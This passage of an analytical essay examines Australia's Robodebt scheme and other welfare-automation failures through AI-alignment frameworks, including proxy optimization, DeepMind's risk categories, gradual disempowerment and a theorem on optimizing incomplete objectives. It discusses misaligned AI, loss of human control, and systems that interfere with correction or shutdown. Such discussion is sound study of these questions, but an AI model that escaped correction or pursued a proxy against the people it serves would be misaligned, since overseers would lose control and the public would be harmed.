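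They don't regard the change as a disaster. A computer can't turn someone down because it dislikes them, and they cite research in which expert systems greatly improved the legal quality of decisions. They worry about who checks the designers. In both of their examples, legislators had changed the law to suit automated decisions, whereas Robodebt's designers automated a method that the existing law did not allow.

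Bovens and Zouridis also say that an agency becomes system-level only if legal experts and system designers dominate it and managers who care about efficiency back them. Human Services had the managers and the designers, but when it planned Robodebt it did not ask its lawyers whether averaging was lawful.

### What automation added

Clarke, Michael and Abbas describe Robodebt's main purpose as cutting labour costs and recovering more overpayments. These aims are closely connected because the cost of a review determines which cases are worth pursuing. Suppose an officer's review costs A$500 and a computer's costs A$50. An agency has 20,000 strong cases that bring in A$2,000 each on average, and 300,000 weak ones that bring in A$200 each.

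| | Net gain with officers | Net gain with a computer |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 strong cases | A$30 million | A$39 million |
| 300,000 weak cases | −A$90 million | A$45 million |

An agency that wants revenue will ignore the weak cases until it gets the computer, and then pursue all of them. Its goal hasn't changed, and the software hasn't acquired one. Suppose that A$160 of the average A$200 collected per weak case comes from people who owe nothing. An agency that counted only genuine debts would count A$40 per weak case against a cost of A$50, so it would still leave those cases alone. The two agencies behave identically when reviews are expensive, so the choice of proxy matters only once reviews become cheap.

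The larger and faster a system is, the more people a mistake can affect before the agency discovers it. Robodebt's letters went to more than a million people, and Clarke and his co-authors found that some of those people received between four and ten follow-ups. If an agency sends 20,000 letters a week and needs six months to look into a complaint, it will send another 520,000 before it finds out whether the complaint was right.

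Automation also removed people who might have stopped an error. Suppose each of 500 officers has a 1 per cent chance of noticing that a rule is wrong and getting it fixed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. With five system designers instead, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. The true gap would be smaller, because real officers share managers and many beliefs, so their chances are not independent. But officers also make different mistakes, whereas a faulty rule makes the same one every time. Chin and colleagues point out that systems built on humans are less prone to correlated failures.

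Staff also supply unwritten knowledge. According to Chin and colleagues, a group never fully specifies what it wants from its members and relies on them to know, for example, that they shouldn't embarrass the company. An officer asked to find more overpayments will usually understand that they have to be real.

That understanding can be an obstacle to a manager with a target. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a delivery company that gives its drivers more freedom to deal with problems must accept that they may use it against the company's wishes. Michigan's contractor saw staff discretion the same way when it recommended automation to overcome employees' reluctance to find fraud. The software suited the job because it had no goals that could conflict with the plan.

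Having people in the process is not enough to prevent this. The Dutch grant officials were still formally responsible when they were pressing the button. Chin and colleagues give a newer example from South Korea. In May 2026, Starbucks there used a slogan from an AI tool on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, and many people thought it mocked the country's pro-democracy movement. The promotion had reportedly gone through seven people and four stages of approval, and some of the seven had signed off without opening the attachments.

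### Every office with a spreadsheet

If an agency and its software can be one optimizer, so can a café owner and a spreadsheet of prices. Critics could fairly say that the term is then too broad to distinguish the systems worth worrying about.

The café owner is an optimizer with or without the spreadsheet, in the ordinary sense of someone who adjusts prices to make more money. Any combination that contains an optimizer could be called one, just as Flint's money-making system includes a liver. It is more useful to ask what each part contributes, and a fair way to find out is to imagine the system without it. By this test, the officials directed the system, and the software greatly increased how many people they could reach. Human Services could still have pursued savings without the software, but with far fewer reviews. If the officials had been absent, the software would have kept averaging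 incomes until someone turned it off, and nobody would have reworded a Cabinet proposal to protect it.

A sensible standard would be to count an agency and its software as one optimizer only when people check the software's results against an objective and adjust the software in response. That excludes an office that keeps staff birthdays in a spreadsheet. The café owner meets the standard but is harmless because the café is small and customers can go elsewhere. Robodebt meets it to some extent, since managers watched the savings and resisted changes that might reduce them.

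A bolder claim is that an agency and its software together might have had a goal that neither had alone. The Australian case can be explained without this claim, because the officials' own conduct accounts for the steering. Michigan would be a better test, since it had no known revenue target. But after the director there turned off the automated findings, the agency and its software did nothing to bring them back.

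### Slow, divided and full of people

Institutions are unlike the optimizers in most arguments about AI risk. They take months to change a letter, their departments disagree, and their members can refuse orders. They also lose information. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", treats corporations as bad AIs built out of people, which pass information down a hierarchy well but up it poorly. Human Services also passed information up poorly, as Karen Harfield found when she raised the averaging problem.

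An institution's slowness is less reassuring once it has software. The department could act against 20,000 people a week without reconsidering anything, and it remained slow only at correcting itself. The division between departments is not much of a safeguard either if an official in one can mislead another, as Withnell did.

A better objection is that people inside an agency can refuse to go along. Renee Leon moved to end Robodebt and the Solicitor-General advised against the scheme, and neither had to overpower the software. An AI that pursued savings and ran the whole process would have had nobody like them inside it. But refusal only works where the process needs someone's agreement. Robodebt needed agreement for the scheme as a whole, but hardly any for an individual debt if the recipient didn't respond.

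Yudkowsky's objection to calling corporations superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human, is about ability. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out his view that they are superhuman at work that many paid people can do in parallel, but on other tasks range from worse than an individual to about as good as a very capable one. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence. Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom keeps the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people.

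Welfare agencies fit this pattern well. Comparing a million tax records is easy to divide up, and an agency with a computer does it better than any person could. But a large department with every resource it needed misjudged whether the law allows averaging, a question that is harder to divide up.

So Robodebt was not a small superintelligence, but the department could still have been optimizing. A chess program optimizes very well, though it is far less versatile than a department. Yudkowsky's comparison also describes organizations that depend on people for difficult judgements. The same limits might not apply to an agency that gave its legal and policy work to capable AI systems.

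### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think institutions could cause a catastrophe in this way even if no AI ever tried to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but don't do so automatically. People keep them in line partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote or what they buy. More importantly, these systems depend on human work. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials can't neglect them completely.

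Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to a state funded by oil. Such states depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. Officials also connect a state to its people, because they apply the law with some judgement and can refuse orders. Governments will still want to replace them with AI, because it works continuously, costs less in the long run and doesn't challenge authority out of personal conviction.

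According to this argument, as AI takes over these roles, institutions will follow their existing incentives more effectively, including the ones that are bad for people. Problems in one system will spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to influence the law. Eventually people might not control enough resources to survive. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its local instructions required.

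That last step makes this account fit Robodebt much better than a story about a rogue machine does. The software followed its rule, caseworkers no longer examined most cases, and the department kept pursuing savings. The fit is only partial, because Kulveit and colleagues describe AI that replaces people in almost every role, whereas Robodebt automated one kind of review.

Welfare agencies would matter more in the future Kulveit and colleagues describe. If AI did most paid work, governments might support people by taxing AI profits, but the researchers warn that this would shift the burden instead of removing it. People would depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on their taxes. Far more people would then be in the position of someone who has 21 days to answer a letter from Centrelink.

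*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents, none of which causes a single defining event. A search for the misaligned optimizer might find nothing in this scenario, because inspectors could test and pass every program in every department and still miss the danger.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe technology driving events while society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that their feedback loops only make the risks worse. Jedlička argues that people in real societies interpret events, form movements and fight back, so a trend can stall or reverse. Even the expectation of advanced AI might set off a major social conflict before the technology arrives.

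The criticism is right that the scenario includes little about how resistance might succeed, but it is a bit unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolutions. They also ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that AI would weaken the means of doing so. The disagreement is about how much of people's ability to notice and coordinate would survive.

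Robodebt had feedback of both kinds. The forecast savings encouraged the government to extend the scheme, while complaints, press reports and lawsuits eventually stopped it, more than four years after the first unlawful claims. This gives some support to Jedlička, but it does not test what Kulveit and colleagues predict, because people still did all the complaining, reporting and judging.

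## If something was optimizing, with whom was it misaligned?

The strongest candidate for an optimizer in these scandals is a government department that used software to do most of the work of protecting a savings forecast. Whether to call it misaligned depends on whose objective it departed from. Chin and colleagues likewise point out that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it.

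### Five parties to Robodebt

The programmers' specification was the written rules they had to turn into code. Glenn examined these rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. He also pointed out that the supposed error rate of about 20 per cent was the share of people who received a letter, explained the discrepancy and owed nothing. The share was similar under the old manual process, and the letter was meant to ask for an explanation. So apart from bugs such as the double-counted employers, the code matched its specification.

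It also suited Human Services' aim of saving money as long as the forecast stayed in the budget, so it is hard to call the software misaligned with its operators.

Ministers are a harder case because they may have wanted several things. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the finding that he had not misled Cabinet. If he believed the measure needed no new law, he got the savings forecast he wanted but not the lawful scheme he thought he was proposing. Some ministers may also have wanted to look tough. In her preface, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Holmes wrote that welfare fraud was tiny, that ministers had long given a different impression, and that anti-welfare rhetoric is useful in election campaigns. A scheme that frightened recipients would have been consistent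 with that aim.

The conflict with the law is much easier to establish, because comparing the debts with the legislation doesn't require deciding whether the software had goals. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. The Social Security Act counted income when a person "first earned, derived or received" it, and a yearly average ignores that timing.

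Recipients did not all lose in the same way, since averaging gave some of them a smaller debt than they owed. But they all had an interest in correct payments and a fair chance to respond. The Royal Commission, quoted in Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, said that people were "traumatised on the off-chance" that they owed money.

| Party | What it wanted | Did the scheme provide it? |
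|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Code that followed the written rules | Yes, apart from bugs |
| Human Services | A large savings forecast | Yes, for several years |
| Ministers | Savings and, on Morrison's account, a lawful scheme | Only in part |
| Parliament, through the Act | Income counted in the right fortnight | No |
| Recipients | Correct payments and a fair process | No, though it undercharged some |

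Chin and colleagues distinguish vertical alignment, between part of a system and the goals above it, from horizontal alignment, between its parts. Human Services failed at both, because its plan conflicted with the Act it was supposed to administer and with the other department's reading of that Act. The software was well aligned with Human Services, so it repeated the department's conflict with the law in hundreds of thousands of cases.

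### Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk

A widely used way of sorting harms from AI comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, were mainly concerned with preventing severe harm from very capable AI, but they meant their four kinds of risk to apply to AI in general:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use one to attack a power station.
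- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it the line needed repair.
- Structural risks: harm comes from many people, organizations or AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

These kinds can overlap, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that they cover everything.

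"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. Intrinsic reasons are those found in the system or its training, and the system doesn't need to be able to state them. One of the paper's examples is a program that helps decide on loans and rejects too many applicants from minority groups because part of the model changes its evaluation according to group. By contrast, if an AI tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral but has no information about the funeral, the joke is a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the AI.

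Robodebt's averaging rule does not count as misaligned under this definition because, although the software caused the harm, its designers had chosen to divide income evenly. It isn't misuse under Shah and colleagues' definition either, because Human Services developed and used the system, so no separate developer's intent was violated. Their definition suits a company that sells a chatbot to strangers better than a government that designs its own software. The scheme may well qualify as misuse under the broader definition, which is harm done by serving an operator's wrongful aim.

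Parts of Robodebt were mistakes. When the software treated someone as having ignored a letter sent to an old address, it lacked the crucial information that the address was out of date. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee and says that people failed to judge the machine's limits. That failure is a human mistake, whereas Shah and colleagues' category concerns information the AI system lacks.

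The scheme was partly a structural failure, since it involved two departments, a budget process and a burden of proof that fell on recipients. But no individual could have prevented a purely structural harm, and an honest answer from Mark Withnell in February 2015 might have stopped the plan or forced the government to ask Parliament for a new law. The Royal Commission still recommended structural remedies, including that every new budget proposal state whether it needed a change in the law to operate lawfully, separately from whether it needed one to authorize spending, and include any legal advice on the point. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process.

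The trained classifiers fit the misalignment category better. The first version of Amsterdam's Smart Check wrongly flagged non-Western applicants more often because of patterns in the model. The developers plainly did not endorse this, since they retrained it. This case closely resembles the loan example. In the Dutch childcare case, officials probably gave the model nationality as an input deliberately. If so, they endorsed the reason for the harm, and the model was misaligned with privacy law and the families but not with its designers. Rotterdam falls between the two. The city chose language skills as an input but never ran its own check for bias, so it is hard to say what it would have endorsed.

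The answer differs between parts of MiDAS. People made the rule that treated "I needed the money" as fraud, and the agency's leaders kept the decision trees against advice, so in that respect the software was not misaligned with the agency. The man whose faxed form never reached the software was harmed by a mistake very similar to the joke at the funeral.

A weakness of these definitions is that, read literally, they count almost any harmful software bug as misalignment. They would include Robodebt's double counting of wages, which came from a flaw in the software that no designer would have endorsed. Shah and colleagues were writing about trained models, whose flaws can be very hard to find and remove, but even a trained model can be misaligned in their sense without being an optimizer. Smart Check can meet their definition without having a goal, so it is poor evidence for arguments about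 machines that pursue goals.

### Misuse and the operators' losses

The argument that Robodebt was misuse is that officials wanted savings and chose an unlawful way to get them, and the software carried out their instructions. If people still made the decisions, as van den Hengel argued in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's statement, making the software follow instructions more closely would not have helped recipients.

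*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, but that many current methods of aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because an AI that reliably does what people want is also useful to people who want something terrible. The paper adds that alignment need not have this effect in principle, and that good governance is essential to reducing the danger. Michigan provided a small example of this general trade-off when it replaced reluctant staff with software that readily found fraud.

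The argument also holds only if the operators' aim was wrongful, but recovering genuine overpayments is legitimate. The method was wrong, and officials knew different things about it. "Misuse" describes Withnell's conduct better than that of the colleagues who sincerely thought averaging was lawful.

One reply is that the scheme may have been misaligned even with the people running it. It cost the government more than it saved, which a department pursuing savings would hardly have wanted.

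But Murray and colleagues point out that the government lost money only because recipients and their advocates fought the scheme for years. Without the court cases, the government would have kept most of what it had collected. Its loss therefore doesn't show that the system failed to do what the government wanted.

The reply is stronger if it is about the operators' instructions instead of the software. People can get what they asked for and still be worse off because they asked for the wrong thing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) begins with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved because this included his food. The paper treats such cases as misalignment between the objective a person states and what the person values, and it proves how badly such cases can turn out.

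### Optimizing an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a person who can change the world only through a robot. Their model makes these assumptions:

1. The person values L features of the world, and more of each is always better.
2. Resources are limited. A state of the world, s, is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises whenever any feature rises. Beyond some point, more of one feature therefore means less of another.
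3. Each feature has a minimum.
4. The robot's objective includes only J of the features, where J is smaller than L, and the person never changes it.
5. The robot eventually pushes that objective as high as the limits allow.

They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If a missing feature were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective.

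Their main theorem concerns U, the total value of the world to the person. The robot will eventually push U below any given level, no matter how low, as long as a feature missing from its objective has a low enough minimum. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind if and only if, for any given value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns help to produce this condition, because each further gain is then worth less compared with what must be given up for it.

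One of their examples is a website that promotes whatever brings in advertising revenue and engagement, while the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community decline. The same kind of limit can describe an imaginary welfare agency. Suppose that the public values savings, accuracy and recipients' peace of mind equally, so that

U = savings + accuracy + peace of mind

and that the agency's resources require

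savings² + accuracy² + peace of mind² ≤ 100

The agency pursues only savings, and cuts the other two equally to get them.

| Savings | Accuracy | Peace of mind | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 7 | 7 | 15.4 |
| 5.3 | 6 | 6 | 17.3 |
| 8.2 | 4 | 4 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At first the agency does some good, gaining 3.9 points of savings by giving up one point each of accuracy and peace of mind. By the end, it gives up four points of each for only 1.8 more points of savings. But savings rise in every row, so managers who look only at savings will think things are still improving. The total stops falling at 10 because nothing in this example can go below zero. The loss could be unlimited only if the omitted features could get much worse and making them worse kept freeing resources.

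Some of these assumptions fit Human Services well. Its objective was clearly incomplete, since a false debt counted towards savings just as a genuine one did. There was also a trade-off, because checking people's actual earnings took staff time. The minimum for distress, meaning the worst it can get, is also very low. According to Information Age, the Royal Commission found that badly implemented automation can cause financial hardship and even death.

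The assumption that the agency pushes its objective as far as possible fits Human Services poorly. The department adopted a harsh method and defended it, but did not keep making it harsher. Glenn records that it planned to have staff help people it had identified as vulnerable, and that it stopped automatically adding the ten per cent fee for people who replied after his office raised concerns. The theorem describes the outcome of complete optimization, not how much harm an agency does by going part of the way. In the table, an agency that stopped at the second row would have done more good than harm. The theorem gives us reason to distrust a savings target that leaves out accuracy, but it does not prove that this one had to end in disaster.

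The model also has only one person, who, like Midas, both makes the wish and suffers its consequences. In Robodebt, officials and ministers set the objective, while recipients suffered most from what it left out. If U is the value to ministers, recipients' peace of mind may hardly count, and the policy may look successful until a court intervenes. If U is the value to recipients, the harm begins much earlier. So even the formal result requires someone to specify whose values matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work.

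They offer two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing anything its objective omits. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, provided the person sets the objective properly. The department's old guidelines, which made averaging a last resort, worked a little like this.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. For the agency in the table, that would mean adding accuracy to the target around the second row. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, avoids destroying things for no gain, and does not interfere with attempts to correct it. Robodebt did badly on all three. It sent 20,000 letters a week, caused distress over debts that the government later had to refund, and lasted longer because officials withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman.

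### A wrong formula that nobody was aiming

A formula can cause harm on this scale without anyone optimizing a proxy. Another Australian example is income apportionment. Klapdor's *Miscalculation*, a briefing for the Parliamentary Library, describes this practice as separate from Robodebt.

Until December 2020, recipients had to report what they earned in each benefit fortnight. Employers' pay periods often started on different days from the benefit fortnights, so a payslip could cover parts of two fortnights without showing which days the person had worked. When officials reviewed such cases, they spread the pay across the days in both fortnights, which the law did not allow. In Klapdor's example, the correct benefit over two fortnights is A$526.50, but spreading the pay this way gives A$463.80, so the person appears to owe A$62.70.

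The government estimates that the method could affect 5.3 million debts totalling A$4.3 billion, owed by 2.9 million people. Officials have traced it to at least 1991 but can't find out when or why it began. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Media Release Income Apportionment Public Statement* attributes it to a misinterpretation of the Act, and AAP's *Ombudsman seeks action over welfare management* reports that the agencies had misunderstood the law.

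Officials could recalculate only a small proportion of the cases they sampled. Most of those debts became smaller, and a few people turned out to be owed money. Thirty years of errors in the government's favour are much more likely to have come from a misunderstanding than from a plot, so they don't prove that it was pursuing revenue. Looking only at debts may also have exaggerated the imbalance, because the sample would not include people whose debts disappeared because of apportionment.

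The two errors also overlap. Klapdor thinks officials probably used apportionment for many of the Robodebt debts they calculated from payslips. That weakens Glenn's assurance that the system could calculate a debt accurately from complete information. The software may have followed its specification and still produced an unlawful debt, even for someone who had kept every payslip.

Investigators could tell a pursued proxy from a plain error by comparing how quickly an agency corrects mistakes that cost it money and mistakes that bring money in. If the agency is merely careless, both kinds should take about as long to fix once discovered. If it fixes the costly ones in two months and leaves the profitable ones for two years, something is protecting its revenue, even if nobody made any of the errors on purpose. The profitable ones should, if anything, be discovered sooner, because people complain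 more about paying too much than about paying too little.

This comparison should start when the agency learns of each error, since it can't protect a mistake it doesn't know about. The legal warnings about Robodebt came in 2014, before the scheme began, and Human Services responded to them by rewording its proposal. Outsiders soon noticed the problem too. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford says he warned about averaging in 2017.

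The agencies became aware of the apportionment problem between October 2020 and early 2021 and asked outside lawyers about it in March 2021. That looks more like trying to understand an error than protecting a target. But they did not pause debt recovery until October 2023, two months after the Ombudsman had made the problem public. In August 2025 the government announced a scheme to pay people up to A$600 each, along with legislation to provide "legal clarity" about the old practice. A wish to limit the cost may explain some of those later decisions, but not where the formula came from.
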